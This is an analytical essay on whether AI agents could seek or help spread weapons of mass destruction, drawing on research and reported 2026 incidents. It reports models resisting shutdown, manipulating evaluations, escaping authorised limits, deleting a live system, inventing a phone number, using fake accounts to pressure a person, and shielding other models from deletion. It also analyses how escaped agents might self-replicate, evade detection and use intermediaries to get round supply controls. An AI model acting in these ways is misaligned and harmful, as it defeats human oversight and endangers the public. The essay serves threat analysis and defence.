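Gallow differs from Turner's group partly because he lets the agent care about more. In the group's theorems, the agent cares only about which states it reaches. Gallow lets it also care about how it gets there, so an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi may dislike taking time off to conquer anything. That seems closer to real decisions. Even so, he proves that an agent with random desires and n options has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of picking any given one. If one of three options is catastrophic, the agent has at least a 25% chance of picking it.

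Thorstad's best objection is to the way the theorem counts states. Suppose designers replaced the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. By the theorem's logic, most reward functions would now favour Dreamland, so the danger would be easy to remove. One could reply that a clever agent would see all these states as equivalent, but then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour. Thorstad also points out that most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would have them rob an old lady instead of helping her across the street, yet it doesn't follow that they are decent by luck.

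Other philosophers have attacked different parts of the thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that existing accounts do not support the frightening conclusions.

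The thesis also has defenders. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense, but that this often predicts little because an agent's options can't be ranked by power without knowing its goals. The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If Tarsney is right, it is least informative about an agent with modest resources, when weapons controls would have the best chance of working. *The Veto Variable* (2026) derives the incentive from premises about an agent's persistence instead of assuming random goals, but calls the result "an incentive, not a prediction".

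The goals of a real AI system come from training, not a random draw, and it is unclear whether training makes them more or less dangerous. Thorstad argues that language models learn a good deal about morality from human text, which makes wildly destructive goals less likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that power often helps an agent succeed, so training that rewards success may also reward seeking power. It cites an experiment in which language models trained to maximise their score in a game took the most power-seeking actions. Punishing such behaviour may only teach a model to hide it.

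A threat analyst also depends less than the philosophers do on showing that most misaligned systems would seek power. Most extremist groups never seek a weapon of mass destruction, but governments still plan for another group like Aum Shinrikyo. If one misaligned system in a thousand sought power aggressively, the general thesis would be false, but the problem could still be serious.

### The dispute over AI intent

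These arguments are about idealised agents, so researchers have also tested real models. They give a model a broad goal and a chance to act against its instructions, then watch what it does. According to the Federation of American Scientists, some models in these tests manipulated the conditions of their evaluation or resisted shutdown. This behaviour does not necessarily show intent.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a UK AI Security Institute paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, warns against reading too much into research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unintended goals. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes, attributed human traits to their animals, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. Many AI experiments have similar weaknesses. The settings are artificial,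 and the prompt may stress a goal so firmly that it more or less instructs the model to misbehave. Evidence that a model can scheme under such conditions is a poor guide to how often it would do so unprompted.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that people give a system access to important decisions only after it has done well in less important ones, and that a system prone to disastrously literal readings of its instructions would fail these earlier trials. This is a good argument against crude failures, but it is weaker for a system that can tell when people are testing it, as leading models now often can.

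Some of the sceptics' evidence is also dated. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model's answer in a chat is a poor guide to what an agent does during a long task.

More recent evidence comes from ordinary use. Bollinger and colleagues describe an observatory that collects conversations users have posted publicly. The observatory, run by the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of incidents of scheming, deception and similar behaviour. Nobody staged these conversations for research, which partly answers the complaint about artificial settings. The complaint about anecdotes still applies, because people post what surprises them and nobody knows how many uneventful conversations there were. As of June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed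 case of loss of control.

An AI can also cause harm without a hostile aim. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business received a routine request to fix a bug. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues say the agent was working as designed.

A weapons programme takes a long series of decisions that serve the same end, usually through many setbacks, whereas one bad decision can cause an outage. Isolated misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that an AI system would become a proliferator, and Summerfield's distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do matters more here than it does for hacking. Researchers can usefully test whether a system persists with an aim when it meets obstacles and whether, as deterrence requires, it changes course when the expected consequences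 change.

### From resources to weapons

Bostrom's list does not include weapons, but he says that an agent with a harmless goal, such as calculating pi, could have a reason to eliminate potential threats if it were able to, and that these might include people. So the case for weapons depends on human opposition. People can switch the agent off, take back its computers or change its goals, and a weapon might stop them. The agent could threaten harm to extract money or concessions. It could also hold a weapon in reserve to discourage anyone from shutting it down, much as states do in the security model, or use the weapon to remove the opposition.

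An escaped agent that wanted to use a weapon to coerce or deter would have to reveal itself, because threats only work on people who know about them. It would also have to convince governments that its weapon was real, and they would then hunt for it. A state can announce a nuclear test and rely on its army for protection. Sobek and colleagues found that even a state is more exposed to attack until its weapon is ready, and an escaped agent would have much less protection during that period.

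Using the weapon may destroy what the agent relies on, because data centres need electricity, spare parts and people to maintain them. Gallow adds that getting rid of humanity might leave a great deal to chance, since the outcome would depend on how people responded, and that a world without other agents might offer fewer choices. Researchers at the think tank RAND have concluded that AI could not cause human extinction without intending to.

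Weapons are also only one of the ways an agent could get what it wants. Bajema and Zarka observe that most people who want to do harm choose conventional means. This probably applies even more to software, which is better at digital work than at physical work. An agent that mainly wanted to keep running might do best by being so useful that nobody wanted to turn it off.

The risk of harming themselves with biological or chemical weapons restrains AI systems less than human groups. A cult that releases a disease may infect its own members, but Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that such weapons may have no effect on AI systems. An AI system could still lose the people who maintain its machines, though this would matter less if robots took over their work.

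An agent seeking resources could also contribute to proliferation more directly, without wanting a weapon itself. Like the members of a supplier network, it could sell its help to a human group. It would only need to value the payment and be indifferent to the consequences. However, its customers could inform on it, as Libya did on the Khan network, and there are many safer ways to earn money.

An AI agent therefore has the strongest reason to seek weapons if it expects people to shut it down, cannot hide or strike a deal, and can manage without human help. That combination looks unlikely in the near future. An agent embedded in an institution has even less reason to arm itself, since the institution already supplies it with computers and protection. But a defence ministry could give such an agent a motive by assigning it goals that involve weapons, and the agent might then pursue those goals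 further than anyone intended.

### The comparison with states at war

Conflicting goals do not have to lead to violence. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides want. Goldstein applies Fearon's answer to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humans. He leaves out much weaker systems because they would pose little danger, and much stronger ones because they would have no need to bargain with us.

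Suppose two sides, A and B, are competing for a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the war destroys a fraction d of the pot. Fighting is then worth this much to each side:

A: p(1 − d)

B: (1 − p)(1 − d)

If each side is equally likely to win and war destroys a fifth of the pot, each expects to get 0.4 of the pot by fighting. Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both. In general, the range of acceptable deals is as wide as the share war would destroy.

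*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises Fearon's two main reasons bargaining still fails. First, states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it. Second, they cannot always trust each other to keep an agreement.

The first problem arises when A thinks its chance of winning is higher than B thinks it is. If the gap between their estimates exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the pot that war would destroy, both expect too much from war for any deal to satisfy them. If war would destroy a fifth of the pot, they can disagree by up to 25 percentage points and still find a deal. Goldstein expects large disagreements between humans and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and many people may assume that software can never be a serious opponent.

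The second problem is trust over time. AI systems keep improving, so an AI that accepts a fair deal today may be strong enough to demand more next year. A declining power has a reason to attack early, and the rising power, which can foresee this, may strike first. Goldstein's examples include Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The comparison with proliferation works well here because a weapon would itself shift the balance of power, so people who discovered an agent trying to get one would have good reason to act before it succeeded. Off switches raise the same difficulty, because an AI that accepts one is weaker in every later negotiation.

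The comparison with states fails when it comes to limiting a war. States at war often hold back because each side has similar things to lose, such as cities, civilians and prisoners. Both can also recognise lines such as a coast, a border or the first use of gas or a nuclear weapon. Goldstein models the choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. Long experience and shared conventions can give states that confidence. But AI systems may have no territory, civilians or cities, so humans would have no equivalent losses to threaten or spare. Their computers may also be inside human cities, where an attack on them would kill people.

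A more basic difference is that states know their rivals exist, roughly where they are and who speaks for them, while an escaped agent may depend on nobody knowing it exists. It cannot negotiate and stay hidden at the same time. If it has copies, it is unclear whether a promise by one would bind the rest. Goldstein's model suits a large and visible group of AI systems better than a single agent in hiding.

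Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from an even bleaker model. They place humans and misaligned AI in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. They propose giving AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as companies can. They argue that a right not to be harmed would have little effect on its own. Contracts and property would let the two sides make many small trades, and over time peace would be worth more to each than a chance of victory.

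The proposal would give an AI system something to lose, which most arguments about deterrence require. But it would also give a misaligned system legally obtained money to hire intermediaries with. Repeated trade prevents conflict only if both sides expect it to continue, and Goldstein's own argument about shifting power suggests that a fast-improving AI might expect soon to be able to take by force what it now has to buy. The proposal looks most promising for AI systems that are already visible, improve slowly and have work to sell.

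### When a penalty deters

Game theorists study rule-breaking with inspection games, in which one party decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to check. Suppose a violation brings a gain g if nobody detects it and a penalty s if somebody does, and call the probability of detection q. The expected value of the violation is:

(1 − q)g − qs

Breaking the rule doesn't pay if this is below zero, which happens when:

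q > g / (g + s)

This formula assumes that a violator who gets caught also loses the gain. If detection comes too late to prevent the gain, the expected value is g − qs, and the condition becomes q > g/s. The table shows both conditions for a gain of 1.

| Penalty | Detection needed if the violator loses the gain | Detection needed if the violator keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 11% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
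| 0.1 | 91% | No level is enough |

Occasional checks are enough if the penalty is heavy, but if it is light, inspectors have to catch nearly everybody in time. Whether an AI can be deterred therefore depends heavily on what counts as a penalty for software.

Deletion, the obvious penalty, deters an agent less if it has copies. Suppose deletion is a penalty of 9 for an agent with only one copy. If there are ten identical copies with the same goal and the authorities find and delete one, the loss is perhaps a tenth as large, and the detection probability needed for deterrence rises from 10% to 53%. With a hundred copies, it is 92%. Dividing the loss evenly is a simplification, but the direction seems right, because an agent that cares about a goal loses little when one of many copies pursuing it is deleted.

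Other penalties could affect all the copies at once. A developer could withdraw a model from service everywhere or retrain it. If Gallow is right that agents tend to favour keeping their present desires, retraining might be a real penalty for them, though Southan, Ward and Semler's argument makes that less certain. Authorities could also confiscate money or cut off access to computers. These measures are much harder to use against an escaped agent than against an embedded one, whose operator still controls the machines.

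Deterrence also requires that seeking a weapon add to the penalty an agent already faces. If people will shut down any escaped agent they find, whether or not it sought weapons, then an escaped agent risks nothing more by seeking one, and no detection probability below 100% would deter it. Criminal law has the same problem when the sentence for robbery is as severe as the sentence for murder. To deter escaped agents, people would have to treat those that stayed away from weapons, or gave themselves up, noticeably better than those that did neither. Salib and Goldstein's trades are one way to do this, though many people would be reluctant to offer a deal to a system that had escaped.

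Deterrence by punishment also requires the agent to know about the penalty, believe in it and give weight to its own future. Deterrence by denial asks for less. Suppose an attempt costs the agent c and succeeds with probability r. Even with no penalty at all, the attempt is not worthwhile if:

r < c / g

If the agent gains 1 from success and loses 0.2 on every attempt, controls that keep the chance of success below 20% are enough to deter it. They help even if the agent miscalculates or does not calculate at all, because they can still block the purchase. But if the agent loses almost nothing by trying again, it may keep trying at very low odds.

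For these reasons, denial probably matters more than punishment when an AI system is seeking the weapon. Punishment still works on the people who help it, because a technician or supplier can go to prison whoever is paying. A system that needs such helpers has to find people who will take that risk or who do not understand what they are working on.

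## What an AI agent has and what it still needs people for

A human proliferator needs money, expertise, staff, premises, time and secrecy, and usually gathers them slowly. An AI agent seeking a weapon would start with plenty of some of these and none of others, and would need people only for what it could not do or obtain alone. Which resources it started with would depend a good deal on whether it had escaped or still worked inside an institution.

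### Two profiles of an AI adversary

Bollinger and colleagues profiled both kinds of agent with the Diamond Model, which cybersecurity analysts have used since 2013 to describe intrusions into computer networks. The diamond's four corners are the adversary behind the intrusion, its capability (skills and tools), the infrastructure it works through (machines, accounts and services), and the victim. Analysts use what they know about one corner to learn about the others. For example, if the same server turns up in two break-ins, the same group may be behind both.

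They chose this model because it starts from what analysts can observe and still works when information about one corner is incomplete. This suits a rogue AI system, since nobody can interview it or its associates. They drew on 14 interviews with specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety, and believe their profile is the first formal one of this kind for a non-human adversary. The table summarizes the two profiles, with the adversary's aim on a separate line.

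| Corner | Escaped agent | Embedded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A leading model, perhaps with copies that share its goals | A system that the institution bought and authorised |
| Adversary's aim | To keep itself going so that it can pursue some other goal | To score well on its assigned measures, such as cost or speed |
| Capability | Coding, planning and persuasive writing, all of which grow with computing power | Legitimate access, wide authority and plausible explanations |
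| Infrastructure | Computing power and accounts that it has to acquire | The institution's own systems and data |
| Victim | Its developer, then cloud companies, then the public | The institution, then everyone who relies on its decisions |

Escaped and embedded agents differ most in infrastructure. An escaped agent has to find everything it runs on, which an embedded agent has from the first day. In the defence ministry scenario, the logistics system reroutes supplies for six months, and the damage shows only when fighting starts and forward positions run short. By then the ministry relies so heavily on the system that overriding it would disrupt operations.

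The two profiles can also describe the same agent at different times. In Bollinger and colleagues' escape scenario, a trusted system first gathers resources inside a laboratory, before any copy of it runs elsewhere. They also mention hybrids, such as an authorised system that starts to acquire resources outside its institution.

They think the Diamond Model breaks down in three places for an escaped agent. Analysts who study a human group map its relationships and communications, but an agent has no associates to map. Analysts can instead trace the laboratory that built it and the decisions that shaped its training, but this becomes harder once the agent has its own infrastructure. The agent's intent comes from training and may not be visible to outsiders. It might also gather resources in hours, whereas human campaigns take weeks or months.

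An embedded agent's actions are easy to attribute because everyone knows which system is acting, but people may mistake its behaviour for efficiency when it has gone wrong. The insider model fits this agent better than the Diamond Model does, because the agent's strength comes from the access, authority and knowledge that its job provides.

The profile of the escaped agent describes the agent's intent as opaque, but also assumes that the agent seeks to preserve itself in order to pursue some goal. That assumption comes from the theory of instrumental goals, and an analyst could mistake it for a finding. Both profiles are also incomplete for analyzing weapons, because the infrastructure they cover is almost entirely digital. They describe how an agent could keep running and gain influence, but leave out workshops, technicians and deliveries.

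### Running without an owner

CNAS's *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control* (Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, autumn 2026) concentrates on the escaped agent. *Guilty On Two Counts*, an AI-written blog post (Hermes, 2026), summarises its main distinction, which is between persistent and sovereign agents. Both run outside human control, but a persistent agent pursues a fixed task with an end, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely and can change its goals. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) likewise describes the worry as agents that never stop, as opposed to agents that go rogue on a task.

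By Hermes' account, the CNAS framework has seven capabilities. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it can do the first two:

- keep its model and computing power running
- revise its own goals

Expanded sovereignty adds five more:

- acquiring resources
- growing a population of copies
- coordinating agents
- resisting shutdown
- improving itself

An agent could have nearly all of these features of sovereignty and still lack the physical means to make a weapon. Sovereignty in this sense matters for proliferation because it makes an agent hard to get rid of, and weapons programmes take time. A persistent agent with a narrow task will probably never have a use for a weapon, but one that expects to defend itself indefinitely might.

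Most of the CNAS report's recommendations, as Hermes summarises them, are for AI companies. CNAS wants them to name sovereign agents in their safety frameworks, test for them, report incidents, and build isolated test environments and off switches. It also wants Congress to make anyone who releases such an agent liable for the harm it does, and it proposes a joint public-private body modelled on the group that fought the Conficker computer worm in 2009.

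*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that could pay for and extend their own operation. According to *On the Loose*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, the paper describes such an agent as one that decides for itself what to do, buys its own computing power, moves between providers, and adapts its behaviour and tools. The essay argues that today's leading systems may already be able to do all this, and that agents of this kind are inevitable. That is a strong claim, since nobody has yet observed such an agent, but one of the essay's reasons is hard to dismiss. Some people have told its author that they intend to release such agents on purpose, in which case the agents would not have to escape.

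### Tests of self-replication

The best-known test is RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025. It divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting a copy of the model's weights, setting the copy up on other computers, and keeping it running there. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. With ten attempts at each task, the best model had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that kept running reliably. The paper concludes that none of the models was yet a credible threat, but that they were improving quickly.

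Later results support the second half of that conclusion. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives success rates on its self-replication tests of about 60% for the best models, up from about 5% in 2023. Another benchmark, SOCK, sorts models into levels by how well they copy themselves and how well the copies persist. According to Bollinger and colleagues, models reached the lower levels.

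These tests could overstate or understate what current agents can do. They took place in simplified settings, often one step at a time, and a chain of steps is harder than any single step. If an agent has a 60% chance at each of five independent steps and gets one try, its chance of completing all five is about 8%. But the models tested are now old. RepliBench suggested that full replication might be a few model generations away, and companies have released several generations since. A reassuring result can change quickly as models improve at each step. If the chance at each step rose to 95%, the chance of completing all five would be 77%.

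In the CRUX project, researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave an agent a more everyday task. They asked it to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which meant dealing with Apple's forms and reviewers. It succeeded for about $1,000, with one human intervention that turned out to be unnecessary. Partway through, it reorganised its work without being asked and cut its running costs to a tenth. It also made up a phone number when it could have asked its operators for the right one, and the researchers discovered this only when they later read the logs.

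This was one agent doing one legitimate task, so we can't infer a success rate from it. It shows that an agent can get through a bureaucratic process designed for people while using its own resources sparingly. The invented phone number is more relevant to suppliers of sensitive goods, who also rely on customers to fill in forms truthfully.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face by AI models. The models were loose on the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece from Rep. Lieu's office. They reached at least four outside services and targeted a customer of another AI company. According to Hyperdimensional, no human knew of the intrusion or had approved it.

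The models did not copy their weights or look for other computers to run on, though both would have made sense if they had been trying to survive a shutdown. This may matter more for proliferation than what they did. They ran on OpenAI's machines throughout, so someone could have shut them down as a last resort. In CNAS's terms, they were at most persistent agents, pursuing a task with an end well past the limits that people had set.

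Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reported no resulting harm. It also replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model, when asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

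The fake accounts are the most interesting part for a study of intermediaries, because the model was trying to manipulate a person whose cooperation it needed. Similar behaviour towards a laboratory technician or a sales clerk would be dangerous even without a deep motive.

In September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes are a good defence against an agent on OpenAI's own machines, but they would not affect a copy already running elsewhere.

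According to Hermes' summary, CNAS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the other companies that disclosed escapes during hacking tests, and it treats the summer's events as warning shots.

Several commentators put the blame on people. The National Interest (2026) points out that somebody at OpenAI had lowered the model's safety limits for the test, and that people had also designed the test environment and given the agents a tool that could reach the internet. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta 2026), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds deep flaws in both the security practices of leading laboratories and the rules that govern them. This criticism seems right, and it supports the idea that deployment matters as much as capability. But it is only partly reassuring, because every organisation makes decisions like these, and a threat model has to allow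 for some of them being bad.

The incidents are good evidence that agents can act outside their authorisation, against real targets, for days. A weapons programme would also need an agent that tries to keep itself running and pursues a long project of its own. The incidents are weak evidence that any agent would try to keep itself running, and they show no sign of an agent pursuing such a project.

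### Money, expertise and time

Most software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but a large AI model needs expensive computing power for every hour it works. An escaped agent therefore has to earn a living. Hyperdimensional expects such agents to take on freelance jobs online, and expects competition among them to push pay down to subsistence level. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. If N copies each earn w dollars an hour and cost k dollars an hour to run, their yearly surplus is:

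Surplus = N × (w − k) × 8,760

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. A hundred copies that each cleared one dollar an hour would make about $876,000 a year, which is less than Aum Shinrikyo was willing to spend on its weapons. If competition pushed w down to k, the surplus would be zero no matter how many copies there were.

Crime pays better, and according to the essay, many such agents would probably turn to it. The essay also suggests that operating independently may not be profitable, in which case there would be few such agents. An agent that cuts its own costs tenfold, as the one in the CRUX test did, would find it easier to make a profit. Overall, money looks like a real limit on an escaped agent, though an able one could probably overcome it. An embedded agent may control a budget far larger than any cult's, but the money belongs to an institution whose accountants may notice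 if it is misused.

An AI agent's greatest strength is expertise. Aum had to recruit its scientists, and the states in Sagan's histories had to train theirs or win them over. A leading model already has working knowledge of most academic fields. Bollinger and colleagues cite evidence that, as of early 2026, agents could complete well-defined software tasks that take human experts more than four hours, and that the length of tasks they could complete was doubling about every seven months. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The same model can also write a contract, read a regulation and translate a manual, while a small human group would need several people to do all three.

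Time is only partly an advantage for an agent. It does not sleep, age or lose interest, whereas Aum's short attention span was one of the cult's main failings. But planning faster doesn't make concrete set sooner or a licence arrive earlier. An escaped agent would also have to stay free for as long as the work took. The OpenAI models had four days, while Aum worked on its weapons, with interruptions, for about five years. An embedded agent would probably stay in place longer, but its institution may replace it with a newer model at any time, even if nobody suspects it.

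### Staff, premises and secrecy

For digital work, an agent can use copies of itself as staff. They need computing power but no salary, and they have no families to whom they might reveal the work. They may also be more loyal than human subordinates. Bollinger and colleagues cite experiments in which models acted to stop people from deleting other models. Summerfield's objections could apply to this sort of laboratory behaviour, so the experiments don't support a strong conclusion, but people building threat models should not rely on one copy informing on another.

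Physical work still requires people or machines. An agent can hire people, and the project page for *Self-Sovereign Agent* points to platforms such as RentaHuman, through which agents already pay humans to do physical tasks. It adds that self-sovereign agents could become employers. But an agent would not fully control its workers, who can resign, make mistakes, ask what the work is for or call the police.

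Principals have often used people who did not understand what they were doing, as Aum probably did with many of its ordinary members and the Khan network may have done with its Malaysian factory. But Aum's leader, Asahara, also had an inner circle who understood the work and could see when something had failed, report it (not always honestly) and try again. If an AI principal relied only on unwitting helpers, they would have trouble noticing when a task had gone wrong because they wouldn't know what it was for.

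An agent could try to recruit people who have the knowledge it lacks. Some might help for money, out of ideology, or because they had come to believe in the agent. It would then have associates, and most of the weaknesses of a human conspiracy.

Premises raise a similar problem. The agent itself needs at most space in a data centre. It may not need even that, since Bollinger and colleagues describe an agent that never copies its weights and keeps buying access to a model from commercial providers, though it would then depend on their willingness to serve it. Weapons work needs a building, which has an owner or a tenant, neighbours and an address. Hyperdimensional suggests that society might bar agents without a responsible human from buying property, and that only agents tied to such a human should be able to operate heavy equipment. An embedded agent at a defence ministry or a chemical company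 would already have premises within its reach, along with people whose job is to carry out instructions.

An agent on its own has no accomplices who could reveal its secret, and accomplices were the source of many of the tips and defections in the histories of human programmes. However, it does all its work on someone else's computers, so it leaves traces. An embedded agent hides by giving explanations that satisfy the people who ask. Each person either kind of agent brings in makes secrecy harder to keep, so an agent is most likely to be exposed when it tries to get the resources it lacks.

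### RAND's four requirements

A 2025 RAND study went further into the physical side than most. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed it, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat to humans, and tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change. They considered only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, and set aside whether it would have that goal.

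They found that extinction would be very hard to bring about but could not rule it out. None of their scenarios could happen by accident, and an AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without humans to support it

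The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute dispute the first requirement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligent system could cause extinction without aiming at it. People could die as a side effect of whatever it was building, or because it found them inconvenient. They also reject the idea that people should be able to describe in advance how extinction would happen, since a chess player can be sure of losing to a much stronger program without predicting its moves.

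Their point about side effects is good, and it fits the theory of instrumental goals better than a bare wish to exterminate. It conflicts with Vermeer's claim less than it first appears to, because a system can deliberately carry out a large project without caring about the deaths it causes. The chess comparison is reasonable for a system that far exceeds human ability, but it is harder to assess because it could support almost any prediction and gives an analyst nothing to check. It also assumes that the system can act as freely as its human opponents, when a system without a body would still need people to carry out the physical steps of its plan.

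RAND used extinction as its threshold, which is much higher than the one a proliferation analyst would use. An actor that acquired one weapon and threatened a city with it would be a very serious proliferator but would come nowhere near causing extinction. Of the four requirements, only control of physical systems and the ability to persuade people and hide clearly apply to that case. An agent that wanted a weapon for bargaining would not need to aim for extinction. It also would not need to survive without human upkeep, since it would be relying on people to keep the power stations running. The study is therefore less reassuring about proliferation than about extinction.

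Machines could meet some of the need for physical control. As Hyperdimensional notes, an agent could operate any equipment that people connect to the internet, and they may connect much more of it. For now, though, people still have to do most of the work of building, loading and repairing that equipment.

### Whether hands-on skill still limits weapons work

Much depends on how skilled those people have to be. Some knowledge is tacit, which means people learn it through practice and find it hard to put into words, like how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons design relies so heavily on tacit knowledge that the weapons could in a sense be "uninvented" if designers stopped working and passed nothing on. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that past bioweapons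 programmes struggled less with finding information than with using it, and that their success depended on how well they organised and shared practical experience. The experts Bajema and Zarka consulted for the Pentagon in 2025 still counted hands-on skill among the serious barriers.

Others think the tacit knowledge barrier has become much lower or was always exaggerated. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a protection. They think people can put much of this knowledge into words, and AI models can then pass it on.

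In a large experiment on ordinary laboratory work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Only about 5% of the group with AI and 7% of the group without it completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Both camps can cite these results, since practical work remained hard for beginners but AI may have helped a little. The models date from mid-2025, so the results are a poor guide to what current ones could do.

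The debate over tacit skill concerns a human who wants a weapon and asks an AI system for advice. When the AI system is the principal, it has to rely on other people's skill, and the question becomes whom it has to hire. If tacit skill still matters, the agent needs experienced specialists, who are few, have careers to lose, and are the most likely to recognise what they are working on. If good instructions can replace experience, the agent could use a much larger pool of people, most of whom would be less likely to understand the purpose of the work.

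An agent with money can also buy skill, because many legitimate firms do technical work under contract. Hiring one would give the agent experienced staff and proper premises in a single transaction, but it would have to present itself as a customer with a name, a purpose and a means of payment.

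## Access to materials and the checks at the point of supply

An AI agent can order materials, but a person, a firm or a machine has to receive and handle them on somebody's premises. Bajema and Zarka expect some technologies that turn digital designs into physical results, such as 3D printing and gene synthesis, to link AI to weapons development. But the owners of these machines decide what to connect them to, and the manufacturers can build checks into them.

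Public policy work discusses four broad kinds of access:

- buying from a supplier
- working through an intermediary
- acting through an institution or automated laboratory that has deployed the AI system
- reaching stocks that a state holds

Controls on the supply of materials check different things, such as the item, the buyer, the stated use or the person on site. Whether a control would still work against an AI principal depends largely on which of these it checks.

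### Export licences and end-user statements

A company that sells a sensitive item abroad may need an export licence from its government. For chemical and biological items, many governments coordinate their rules through the Australia Group, an informal body with 43 participants, including the European Union and all its member states. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes the group's common lists of goods, software and technology, where "technology" means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Emailing a controlled design can therefore require a licence, just as shipping a machine can. The controls generally exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain.

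An item on an export control list needs a licence whoever is buying it. Governments also have "catch-all" controls for unlisted items, which require a licence if the exporter knows, or the authorities have told it, that the item might be going to a weapons programme. Catch-all controls therefore depend on the exporter or the authorities having information about the buyer or the destination.

Before granting a licence, officials commonly ask for an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the item, where and for what purpose, and often promises not to pass it on without permission. Officials can compare the statement with what they know about the firm, and whoever signs a false one may face prosecution. These checks rely on the signer being a real person who knows what the item is for, which has long been uncertain with human proliferators. People who believe a cover story,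 as the owners of the Khan network's Malaysian factory said they had, can sign an inaccurate statement in good faith. The only new difficulty with an AI principal is that there might be nobody in the chain who knows the real purpose.

### Screening of DNA orders

Synthesis firms make DNA to order, mostly for research and medicine. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that every order shows who the customer is and what they want, and firms can check both.

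In sequence screening, software compares the order with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. This is cheap, and free tools exist. In customer screening, the firm confirms the customer's identity and that they have a legitimate reason for the order. Staff look at the customer's institution and publications, and check the name against sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. Cost matters because some of a firm's competitors don't screen.

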